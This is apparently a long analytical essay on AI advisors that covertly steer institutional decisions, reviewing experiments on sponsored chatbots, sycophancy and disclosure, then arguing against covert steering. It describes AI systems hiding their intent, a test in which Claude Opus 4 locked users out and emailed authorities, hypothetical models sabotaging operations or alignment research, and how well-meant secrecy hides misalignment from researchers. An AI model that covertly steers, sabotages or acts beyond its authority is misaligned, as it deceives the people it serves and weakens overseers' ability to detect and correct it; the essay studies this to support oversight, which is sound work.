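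Chatbots that hid their intent were less persuasive but harder to detect. A cautious vendor would face the same trade-off with the board. These chatbots used fewer flattering details about the books they were promoting and described the other books more fully. The effects were similar across all five models.

A defender of sponsored advice could argue that participants weren't harmed. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

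Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) respond to that defence in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by studying a choice that has a right answer. At the University of Bayreuth, they had investors choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One had a higher purchase fee and the other a higher management fee. Participants decided how much to invest before they saw the exact fees, and for any given amount, one fund left them with more money whatever the market did. For example, someone who invested 100 units a period would end up about 2% better off in the fund with the lower management fee.

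Without advice, 64% of 300 investors chose the better fund. The others could consult an adviser that the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The chatbot's model, GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, so an inability to identify the better fund doesn't explain its bad advice.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
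|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

The same chatbot could improve or worsen decisions, depending on its instructions. Being able to choose well alone offered limited protection. Among people who had invested enough for the fund with the lower management fee to be the better deal, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% chose it when a chatbot promoted the other fund. Some of the 88% may have been following a simple rule, such as always avoiding high management fees, that a chatbot could easily talk them out of.

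Users' ratings of an AI advisor may not reveal that it is steering them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three drug company shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preselected ranking, and ranked them again. The evidence supported several reasonable rankings. For half of the participants, the AI framed the same evidence around their personal circumstances and values, which raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. This framing made no detectable difference to how trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct participants found the AI. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

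Participants reported feeling more influenced when the AI tailored its arguments. An office that wants a warning sign would do better to ask staff how much the advisor influenced them than whether they liked it. But staff might report strong influence only because the advice was good.

An advisor can also steer before it recommends anything. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to suggest a restaurant. It asks whether the user wants meat or fish, then whether the place should be elegant or informal, and each question narrows the choice. If an AI advisor asked the Senate aide how many lives a priority bill should save, the question would favour the pandemic bill without mentioning it, and a label on the advisor's final recommendations would come too late.

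### Labels and declared interests

Salvi and colleagues gave the group with labels about as much disclosure as any shop is likely to offer. Participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and then saw which ones. People chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time without labels and 55.5% with them. Chance could explain that difference, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, about two weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but even with them people chose sponsored books far more often than they would have by chance.

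Many participants who saw the labels still didn't report any bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the word "Sponsored" but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies the book the chatbot is promoting but doesn't show that the chatbot has given the other books short, dull descriptions.

In the Bayreuth experiment, investors who knew that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice followed its chatbot's advice as readily as investors whose chatbot had no stated interest. Greubel and colleagues conclude that disclosing a conflict of interest may offer little protection. That conclusion is fair for the disclosure they tested, but the disclosure was weak. Investors didn't know how big the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so those who suspected the chatbot couldn't tell which way to adjust. Describing the chatbot as the bank's own may also have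 made it seem more expert, which could have hidden a small benefit from the disclosure.

These results resemble those for nudges, where disclosure made little difference on average. The stakes are higher with chatbots, though, because unlike defaults, they can answer objections.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The best-known evidence that disclosure can do harm comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which 147 students played either advisers or clients. The clients saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed how much money was in them, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down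 a suggested value for a client.

Some advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. The others earned more when the client guessed too high, and only some of their clients knew it. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
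| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Clients who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice than clients who didn't, but the difference was less than $2.50, so their guesses ended up higher. The clients who knew also made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

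Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

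The coin-jar results are harder to interpret because nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice could push a client toward the truth. Clients who knew about the conflict guessed almost exactly right on average, but their errors were larger because their guesses were more scattered. In his dissertation, which has the same title as the article, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain reports a follow-up with 261 people who estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000 on average, and those who had to disclose it by hand suggested $255,000. Clients discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, which tended to improve their guesses, yet disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the jars.

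People also struggle to discount a number even when they know which way it is biased. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figure they saw.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review three lines of later research that found conditions in which disclosure does help. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients learned the true values afterwards and advisers could earn a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

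Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, clients could ask for an adviser to be punished, and the punishment was automatic if the adviser had lied. But a doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely think its drug is best, and no patient can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between provable lies and sincere but biased advice is sound. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had to attract clients. They still conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete.

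It's unclear how much of this applies to AI. As far as anyone knows, models don't feel guilt that disclosure could relieve. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots used almost the same tactics with labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. So the models didn't exaggerate to make up for the warning. But a vendor whose sales fell after it introduced labels could still adjust the chatbot's instructions until sales recovered, and its staff might feel entitled to do so because customers had read the label.

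The findings about clients' behaviour may apply better to AI advisors. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. An aide is unlikely to worry about insulting a chatbot, but she might hesitate to reject its advice in front of the chief of staff who bought it.

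### Sycophancy, a bias that people expect

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and favour what they already seem to think. It makes advice selective, so a minister who likes a policy hears mostly reasons in its favour. This can happen without a hidden sponsor, though a company that kept its chatbot sycophantic to please customers would be making a choice about what they hear.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how AI sycophancy affects people's choices. Each of the 1,500 participants was given ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

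Such a chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to push people further apart. In tasks with a right answer, it also made people somewhat more accurate. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than if they had decided alone.

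In Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, people who are used to flattery from chatbots allow for it and learn something from the facts and objections that remain, much like the board that knows its advisor's policy. The bias does damage when it exceeds what they expect, including when they expect none. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than weekly moved less toward the other side.

This is more encouraging than the coin-jar result, but it offers limited reassurance about steering. People learn about sycophancy through repeated use because they can see the chatbot agreeing with them. A vendor's hidden preference for one health bill might appear in only a handful of memos a year, and the aide would have no reason to expect it. The experiment also did not test committees whose members receive different selections of the evidence.

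### Exposing the tactics as they happen

The most encouraging result for disclosure comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026). Smith, Eslami and colleagues built an interface that tags a chatbot's messages during the conversation if they contain manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity or an appeal to authority. Opening a tag highlights the relevant words and explains how the tactic works and what hidden aim it might serve. The interface also keeps a running summary of the whole conversation.

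All 488 participants asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim, and some had the interface. Participants with the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less toward the agent's aim than those without it. They also rated the agent as less ethical and less reliable, and its advice as more biased.

The design of the disclosure seems to have mattered. In early interviews with 12 people, users read the tags under individual messages but mostly ignored a permanent side panel listing every tactic and aim, which some found overwhelming. One user said they had felt the agent pushing without knowing how, and that the tags made it more apparent. Smith and colleagues dropped the panel, kept the tags and used a shorter summary.

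The 78% figure calls for some caution because every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't separate better judgement from general distrust. An interface that frightened people away from all AI advice would also have reduced the change in their beliefs. Testing the same interface with an honest agent would have shown how often it raised false alarms and how much good advice people rejected. The experiment also measured beliefs rather than decisions and focused on emotional manipulation. If an advisor steers by silently ranking options or omitting a sentence about the insulin bill, there is no flattery for the interface to highlight.

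### Which disclosures help

The disclosures that failed mostly told people that someone had an interest and left them to work out how that interest had affected the advice, which is hard. The board in the model could do it only because it knew the exact rate at which its advisor recommended bad projects. The Bayreuth investors didn't even know which fund the bank preferred. Knowing the direction of the bias isn't always enough either, as the students who read about the slanted population figure showed.

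Disclosure seems to work better when people also have something that helps them correct for the bias. Smith and colleagues' interface explained particular sentences, Cain and colleagues' later participants could compare the biased advice with unbiased advice, and Conlon and Schwardmann's frequent users had long experience of the bias. No experiment has compared these approaches directly, and the studies took place in very different settings, so the pattern is only a reasonable guess.

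In the case of the health bills, a line at the bottom of the memo saying that the vendor has clients in the drug industry would probably do little. The memo would be more useful if it said that the vendor has told the advisor to promote the pandemic bill, and if it included the strongest case for the insulin bill, at the same length and written by someone without that instruction. The aide would then have the information that the steering had removed.

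When the choice has a right answer, a calculation may be better still. Greubel and colleagues propose that an advisor shouldn't recommend a product if an equivalent one leaves the client better off in every case, unless the firm records a reason specific to that client. Investors who saw what each fund would pay after fees wouldn't need to guess at the bank's motives. Few institutional decisions are this clear, but many include a part that staff can calculate.

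The experiments are evidence against relying on a label alone to protect people, but weak disclosure still has value. Even if a label doesn't change the reader's choice, it can help a journalist, competitor or auditor know where to look. The reader also has a claim to know who is addressing her, whether or not she uses that knowledge well.

### From one person to a committee

The experiments with AI advisors described here all studied people deciding alone, usually in a single session and for small sums. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on a real board or ministry. Officials have more time, more knowledge and more to lose than someone choosing an e-book, and colleagues may check their work. Officials can also compare an advisor's past recommendations with what happened, which would bring them closer to the conditions in which Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure helped.

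Expertise alone protects people less than one might expect. Cain cites an experiment in which changing a house's listing price shifted professional estate agents' valuations, although they should have been judging the house itself. Newer models have since surpassed those tested in the AI steering experiments and may be more persuasive.

Voting can reduce the effect of steering or magnify it, depending on how many members it reaches. Suppose five board members choose between the Bayreuth funds by majority vote, without discussion, and each is as likely to be right as the investors were. With no advice, each member has a 64% chance of choosing the better fund, and the majority has a 74% chance. If one member consults a chatbot that promotes the worse fund, the majority's chance falls only to 65%. If all five consult it, as when an institution buys one AI advisor for everybody, each member's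 chance falls to 34% and the majority's to 23%.

This calculation assumes that members make mistakes independently, and it leaves out discussion, which could help a great deal with the funds. A member who works out the fees can show the others the arithmetic, and they can check it in a minute. No similar check can settle whether a pandemic bill deserves priority over cheaper insulin.

An interface like Smith and colleagues' also protects only the person who reads the marked messages. The senator sees just the finished memo, so she would get the warning only if her aide copied it in.

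## Whether any exception to disclosure survives

A developer might ask why an AI advisor should disclose its steering if a label often fails to protect the people who read it, especially when the advisor is steering them toward a good outcome. One answer is based on what institutions owe the people who have to live with their decisions, and it doesn't depend on disclosure improving those decisions.

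### The argument for a duty to disclose

The argument has four premises:

1. An institution must be able to give its own reasons for its decisions.
2. Undisclosed steering makes those reasons false or incomplete.
3. Nobody authorised the advisor to choose the outcome.
4. Choosing an outcome for an institution without authority, in a way that falsifies its reasons, is wrong even if the outcome is good.

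If all four are true, undisclosed steering is wrong even when it leads to a good decision.

Courts sometimes judge an institution's reasons separately from its powers. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The court accepted that he had the power to add it but found his explanation contrived, so it sent the decision back to his department.

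Yet many legitimate decisions come without reasons. A jury does not have to explain its verdict. Legislators may pass a bill for incompatible reasons, and a committee caught in the discursive dilemma has no consistent set of majority views to publish. These cases defeat the premise as stated, but not the weaker premise that an institution's members need to be able to know what they are relying on, so that they can question it and answer for it. For example, a judge may throw out a verdict if someone slipped a juror evidence from outside the trial, even if the evidence was accurate and the jury owed no explanation.

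The claim that steering falsifies reasons is easy to defend for the silent ranking of the health bills. The senator tells voters that she chose the bills most likely to pass and most popular in the state. She believes this, but it is false. The claim is harder to defend when the vendor secretly has its advisor argue for the pandemic bill. If the argument is sound and persuades the senator, her reasons are true and her own. Where she got an idea isn't usually one of her reasons for accepting it, and nobody knows all the causes of their opinions.

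That objection works only if the senator saw an equally good case for the other bills. A sponsored advisor chooses which bill to argue for, so when the senator says she weighed the alternatives, she is claiming more than she knows. Still, her reasons are much closer to complete than under the silent ranking. The complaint against the vendor depends more on the vendor's lack of authority.

The senator's office gave the advisor some discretion, as it would any expert, but only to search for bills that met her criteria. The criteria remained hers, so a defender of steering cannot answer that complaint by appealing to this discretion. The defender might also argue that nobody needs authority to do good, since a passer-by may pull a child out of a river without asking permission. But the passer-by uses only his own strength, whereas the advisor uses the senator's vote, for which she will have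 to answer. OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

People disagree most about the last premise. A consequentialist such as Sidgwick rejects it outright. Many others accept that undisclosed steering wrongs the institution but think a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong, as saving a life outweighs breaking a promise. On that view, the argument creates a strong presumption against such steering, and anyone who wants an exception has to show what overcomes it.

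### Better outcomes

An advisor may be better than its readers at spotting which bills matter. Even then, whether it does more good by steering them secretly or by openly flagging the bill it favours depends on how often it is right and how well readers catch its mistakes.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. A silent ranking gets the advisor's favourite adopted 60% of the time, whether the favourite is a good choice or a bad one. An open flag gets it adopted 50% of the time when it is good but only 10% of the time when it is bad, because readers can check the reasons. Adopting a good choice is worth 1 and adopting a bad one costs 1. If the advisor is right with probability p, the expected benefits are:

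- covert steering: 0.6p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.6
- open flag: 0.5p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.1

Covert steering yields more than the open flag only if the advisor is right more than about 83% of the time. At 70%, it yields 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the open flag.

The result changes if readers ignore almost every suggestion. If they adopted only 10% of the good suggestions and 5% of the bad ones, covert steering would lead to better outcomes than disclosure once the advisor was right about 52% of the time. Better outcomes are therefore most plausible as an excuse for covert steering when readers reject nearly all suggestions. But an office that keeps rejecting an advisor's suggestions may know things the advisor doesn't, so repeated rejection should make the advisor less sure that it is right.

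The calculation also covers only one decision. If the office later discovers the steering, it may distrust every memo the advisor has written, including the good ones. And if the nudge experiments are a guide, disclosure may reduce the advisor's influence only slightly.

### Secrecy that the institution has authorised

Suppose a research council wants to know whether its grants panel favours famous universities. It has its AI advisor send panel members the same proposals under different universities' names and compares the scores. The members have false beliefs about where the proposals came from while the test runs, but they agreed to such tests in advance, and nobody is trying to get a particular proposal funded.

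The test is acceptable only if its scores don't decide real grants. If an applicant loses her funding because the advisor put a less famous university's name on her proposal, the council has made a decision about her based on false information, and she didn't agree to that, even if the panel did. Likewise, in a drill, staff have to learn the truth before anyone acts on the false alarm.

The two examples, like the fake weapons in airport X-ray images, are not steering. A committee that asks for real steering is a more interesting case. Suppose an investment committee knows that it gets carried away by fashionable deals. At a calm moment, it asks its advisor to emphasize the risks more whenever members seem very enthusiastic, without telling them when it is doing so. The members know what kind of influence to expect, its source and its direction, but not which memos contain it.

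This is second-order publicity applied to the committee's own weaknesses. It seems permissible because it respects the committee's authority, and members can truthfully say that they chose to hear more about the risks. However, new members need to learn of the arrangement when they join, any member should be able to ask to suspend it, and the advisor should mark the affected memos afterwards so that the committee can judge whether it helped. The permission also covers only the direction the committee chose, so an advisor allowed to emphasise risk may not single out the risks of one company's rivals.

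### Emergencies

Suppose a river is rising and a city's emergency committee has ten minutes to decide whether to evacuate a district. The forecast puts the peak between four and six metres. The advisor expects the members to waste time arguing about the range, so it reports six metres as the forecast.

Lack of time is a good reason to leave out an explanation, but the advisor had time to write "I recommend evacuating now, because the peak could reach six metres", which is about as short as the false sentence. The committee can act on it at once and ask questions later. If members know that the advisor plans for the worst case, they can also weigh its advice against the danger of moving hospital patients at night.

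Fear of causing panic is a better argument for an exception, but even in 2008 the responsible ministers knew about the Bank of England's secret loans. An advisor that can't safely tell a whole committee can usually tell the person in charge.

A famous Cold War case challenges the rule more strongly. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) recall in *The importance of AI character* that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of an American missile launch. Protocol required him to report an incoming strike, and doing so would very likely have led to full retaliation, but he correctly judged the alarm to be false. In interviews decades later, Petrov said he had told headquarters that the system was malfunctioning, although he was never certain that it was.

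Petrov's superiors therefore heard his conclusion without his doubts. If he had told them that the missiles might be real, someone more willing to launch could have taken over the decision. Few people would blame him for sounding surer than he was. The risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake excuses him. Having only a few minutes to decide would not be enough, just as it would not excuse an officer who misled headquarters about a fuel delivery.

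### An institution about to commit a grave wrong

An advisor that discovers a plan for a serious crime can do several things besides covertly preventing it.

| Response | What the institution learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open objection | That the advisor disagrees, and why | Officials ignore it |
| Refusal | That the advisor won't help | Officials find another advisor |
| Reporting to an outside authority | Often nothing until the authority acts | The authority is complicit, or the report is mistaken |
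| Covert steering | Nothing, unless someone discovers it | The advisor has misjudged the plan, and nobody can correct it |

Open refusal can be enough. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of the 1991 Soviet coup, when the plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Refusal also leaves the institution free to reconsider and lets others see that something is wrong.

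An advisor who strongly opposes a lawful decision can easily come to see it as a grave wrong and be tempted to steer covertly. According to Bob Woodward's *Fear* (2018), Gary Cohn, President Trump's chief economic adviser, took a draft letter off the president's desk in 2017 to keep him from signing it. The letter would have withdrawn the United States from a trade agreement with South Korea, and Cohn thought withdrawal would endanger national security. Trump dismissed the book as fiction. If the account is right, Cohn may have prevented a bad mistake, but voters had elected Trump to make such decisions, and Cohn could have argued with him or resigned in public.

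René Carmille ran the statistical service of Vichy France, which collaborated with Nazi Germany. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black recounts that Carmille delayed the processing of census data and kept his machines from punching the column that recorded whether a person was Jewish. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp. It is hard to know how many people he saved, because the police in Paris had their own card file of Jewish residents and used it for arrests.

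If Carmille had objected openly or refused, the government would have found someone else to run the machines. The authorities he could have reported the plan to were the ones carrying it out. Covert sabotage was probably his only option with much chance of working, and it is hard to believe that he wronged the Vichy government by deceiving it. The argument for disclosure doesn't apply to him, because a government compiling lists of people to persecute has no right to an honest account of why the lists are late.

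An exception survives for humans when the wrong is extreme and nearly certain, open responses would be useless, and deception would probably help without doing comparable harm. These conditions are rarely met in a working democracy with courts and a press, where reporting the wrong usually has some chance of working.

### Effects too small to mention

An advisor's choice of words may slightly influence a decision. A developer could reasonably argue that disclosing every such effect would give readers too many notices to read, and that nobody discloses influences this small.

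This is right about unintended tilts, but a deliberate tilt should be judged by its total effect across all decisions rather than its effect on one memo. If an advisor's tilt changes one grant decision in a hundred, no applicant could show that it affected hers. Over 50,000 decisions, it changes 500. MacAskill and Davidson likewise argue that the total impact across hundreds of millions of interactions could be enormous even when each effect is modest.

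They also set out the opposite view, that nudges from AI advisors will change little because market forces and leaders' priorities matter far more. For example, an AI company's leaders will decide how much computing power to devote to safety whatever their advisor thinks. But if the effects are that small, the steering also does almost no good, so the developer loses little by disclosing it.

### When the advisor is an AI

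Carmille could see what his government was doing, but an AI advisor often sees only what someone has typed or uploaded. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models rarely know a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. An advisor that sabotages plans it judges monstrous is also open to abuse. A rival could plant forged evidence of a planned massacre in a ministry's files to get the advisor to sabotage the ministry's work.

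Even a very accurate advisor would make many mistakes, because real cases like Carmille's are rare. Suppose institutions consult a model ten million times a year, and in ten of those consultations only covert steering could stop a grave wrong. The model flags all ten, but it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It would then steer covertly about 1,010 times, and about 1,000 of those would be mistakes.

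An advisor that is ready to deceive officials to prevent atrocities will sometimes spoil military plans, medical supplies or criminal investigations by mistake, and nobody will know there is a mistake to correct. If the advisor objects openly instead, an official can explain the misunderstanding. Perhaps stopping one atrocity is worth a hundred spoiled memos, as a defender of secret steering could argue, but some of the mistakes would be more serious than that.

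The model has the same disposition in every institution that uses it, so covert steering couldn't stay as rare as Sidgwick's defence of secrecy requires. If honest institutions learn of this disposition, they will have to wonder whether their advisor has mistaken them for criminal ones.

Nobody can yet check an AI model's values well enough to know that it would use permission to steer in secret wisely. A rule against secret steering depends less on those values. An advisor whose aims are slightly wrong will do limited damage if it reliably follows the rule, but if it steers whenever it expects good results, its safety depends on whether its idea of good is right. Similarly, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety that comes from an AI's motivations will depend on the AI rejecting rogue actions as such, rather than on its caring about the same long-term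 outcomes as people do. Those motivations needn't closely resemble human virtue, provided they produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets.

An exception for good causes would give power to the company that decides what counts as good. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies to an employer choosing humanity's future workforce from a wider range of personalities than people have ever had. They also imagine a model of exemplary character that concludes that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. In their alternative, the model helps because it follows clear rules, written with input from both parties, about when it will assist. MacAskill and Davidson don't claim that either choice is the ethical one. But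 the sabotage leaves the armed forces with a less scrupulous advisor, whereas they would have known in advance what to expect from a model with published limits.

A developer can therefore be wrong to train AI advisors to deceive, even though a person in Carmille's position can be right to do so. But in the ten genuine cases, an advisor that only objects, refuses or reports may fail to stop something terrible. An AI's refusal is at least stronger than a person's, because a government that relies on one model can lose the help of every copy at once.

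Reporting wrongdoing needs more care. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and the police in tests where it found serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. A mistaken report could ruin an innocent person, though she would at least learn of the accusation and could answer it. An institution could reduce the danger by naming an inspector or ombudsman its advisor may report to.

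### Forethought's case for AI that volunteers its concerns

An advisor can avoid hidden steering and still care about people other than its user. In Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, published in March 2026, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill argue that developers should give AI "proactive prosocial drives". These are tendencies to actively benefit society, beyond refusing to cause harm, even if that makes the AI slightly less helpful to the user. One of their examples is a city planner who notices that a housing development could flood and suggests better drainage without being asked.

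Their main argument is again about scale. As AI systems come to advise leaders and run organisations, a habit of raising such concerns could reduce the risk of wars, biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power. They add, more tentatively, that a model trained only to be helpful might take on the personality of someone with no concern for others, and that such people in its training data tend to be sociopaths.

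A company could use "prosocial" drives to spread its own values or to soften the public's views on AI regulation. Forethought proposes two safeguards. The drives should be uncontroversial, which rules out, for example, pushing for more or less access to abortion, and companies should be open about them, including by training models to answer honestly when people ask. To decide what is uncontroversial, a company could ask all its users how they would want the model to behave in everyone's conversations, including their own.

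That test is harder to apply than it sounds. Almost everyone favours preventing pandemics, but a particular pandemic bill may raise spending or give officials the power to close schools. An advisor that supports the bill because its aim is uncontroversial ignores the measures people disagree about. A chatbot's users are also a different group from the electorate, and a majority of them may overlook how a policy affects a minority.

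Davidson and MacAskill's other worry is that an AI with a goal such as human flourishing might seize power to achieve it. They would rather train virtues and narrow rules than broad goals, because a rule such as "flag large risks" covers a specific situation, while a goal such as "improve public health" could justify almost anything. They would also rank the drives below rules against deceiving people or resisting human control, and perhaps put them in the model's written instructions, where people can read them. They accept that most of these precautions would reduce the benefits as well as the risks.

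Institutions that want such warnings can ask for them, and many should. A standing request to list unexpected safety problems would take a planning department almost no effort. But the departments that most need the warning may never think to ask.

Forethought's research note on advice for important decisions includes an example in which the user disagrees with the advisor. An executive at an AI company has to divide computing power between teams. The advisor leans toward giving more to the alignment team, which works on making AI do what people intend, and says this is partly for the benefit of society, not just for the company's near-term priorities. The executive dismisses the team's fears as science fiction and asks for help presenting a minimal allocation. The advisor states its disagreement, mentions that many experts take the risks seriously, and then helps him explain the decision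 honestly. The executive gets his way, but he knows which option the advisor favors and can't mistake its advice for neutral analysis.

### How well-meant secrecy hides misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend. In the worst cases it tries to gain power or escape human control. Davidson and MacAskill want people to be able to catch such a model in the act, and they concede that prosocial drives would make this harder.

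Suppose researchers find that a model has been quietly nudging officials toward deploying more powerful AI. This would be a clear warning sign if the model had no prosocial drives, but a model with such drives may have believed that fast deployment was good for humanity. Likewise, a model caught sabotaging alignment research might have feared that the research would help someone build secret loyalties into AI.

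A permission to steer covertly for good causes would make the problem much worse, as another invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and such a model would steer covertly in half of all tests. A well-behaved model that follows a strict rule against covert steering does so by accident in 1% of tests. If researchers catch the model steering covertly in a test, the probability that it is dangerous rises to

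(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

Now suppose well-behaved models are allowed to steer covertly for a good cause and do so in 20% of tests. The same observation then raises the probability only to about 12%, so researchers no longer have strong grounds for withdrawing the model.

Forethought proposes ranking prosocial drives below a rule that a model must not influence a decision unless it openly states and explains its opinion. A model that broke this rule would clearly be misaligned, though perhaps only mildly, since it might have given its concern for society more weight than its developers intended. Keeping the drives narrow also helps, because investigators can then check whether a drive such as "flag cheap ways to benefit the public" explains what the model did.

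Davidson and MacAskill also suggest giving prosocial drives to the models that AI companies sell but not to some of the models they use internally. These internal models would be corrigible, meaning that they accept human direction and correction. They help build the next generation of AI, so a hidden aim in one of them could do the most harm. If a company can't maintain two characters for its models, it could start with corrigible models and add prosocial drives once the risk of misalignment is low.

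This argument against covert steering is strong, but it may weaken if researchers learn to read a model's aims directly, because they would have less need to infer them from its behaviour. Even then, the senator would have a claim to know why a bill was at the top of her list.

### OpenAI's objection to models that pursue the good

OpenAI agrees that AI should benefit humanity but considers this the company's responsibility. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users instead, even when some people dislike the result. OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

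One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Forethought's approach leaves more room for a short comment about the harm to smokers, although its advisor is supposed to avoid remarks that would seem preachy.

OpenAI's worry about its own power is reasonable, but a company still makes moral choices when it tells its models to follow instructions. It has to decide which instructions they will refuse and what they will do when they have none. A model that never raises outsiders' interests also favours whoever gives the orders. OpenAI can answer that a short list of published limits gives it less influence than a general licence to do good, and is easier for people to dispute.

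The gap has narrowed somewhat. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* called for models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec lets a model point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, as long as it doesn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. It also asks models to flag their disagreements, which Mowshowitz welcomes.

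An advisor following OpenAI's approach could mention the pandemic bill if the senator might want to know about it, while Forethought's advisor could mention it for the sake of people other than the senator. But neither may move the bill to the top of her list and let her think her own criteria put it there.

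## Which disclosure rules could bind AI advisors

A rule against quietly promoting the pandemic bill has to specify what the AI advisor or its vendor must disclose, to whom, and when. Company policies and existing laws cover parts of this, though they were mostly written to address other problems.

### What, to whom and when

A vendor or advisor can disclose any of four facts about a memo without disclosing the others.

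| Fact | In the health-bills case | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | A chatbot drafted the memo | The aide |
| Whose instructions | A vendor with a vaccine maker as a client told the advisor to promote the pandemic bill | The vendor |
| Favoured outcome | The memo leans toward the pandemic bill | The vendor, and probably the advisor |
| Method | The pandemic bill comes first, and the insulin bill gets a flat description | The advisor, at least in part |

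The senator learns only that AI helped draft the memo if the label at the top reads "Drafted with AI". If the advisor writes that it thinks the pandemic bill deserves a place, she also learns which outcome it favours, but not that a vendor asked it to favour that outcome. The last column matters because a duty to disclose is useless if it falls on someone who doesn't know the fact. The advisor may never have heard of the vaccine maker, so the vendor has to disclose that interest.

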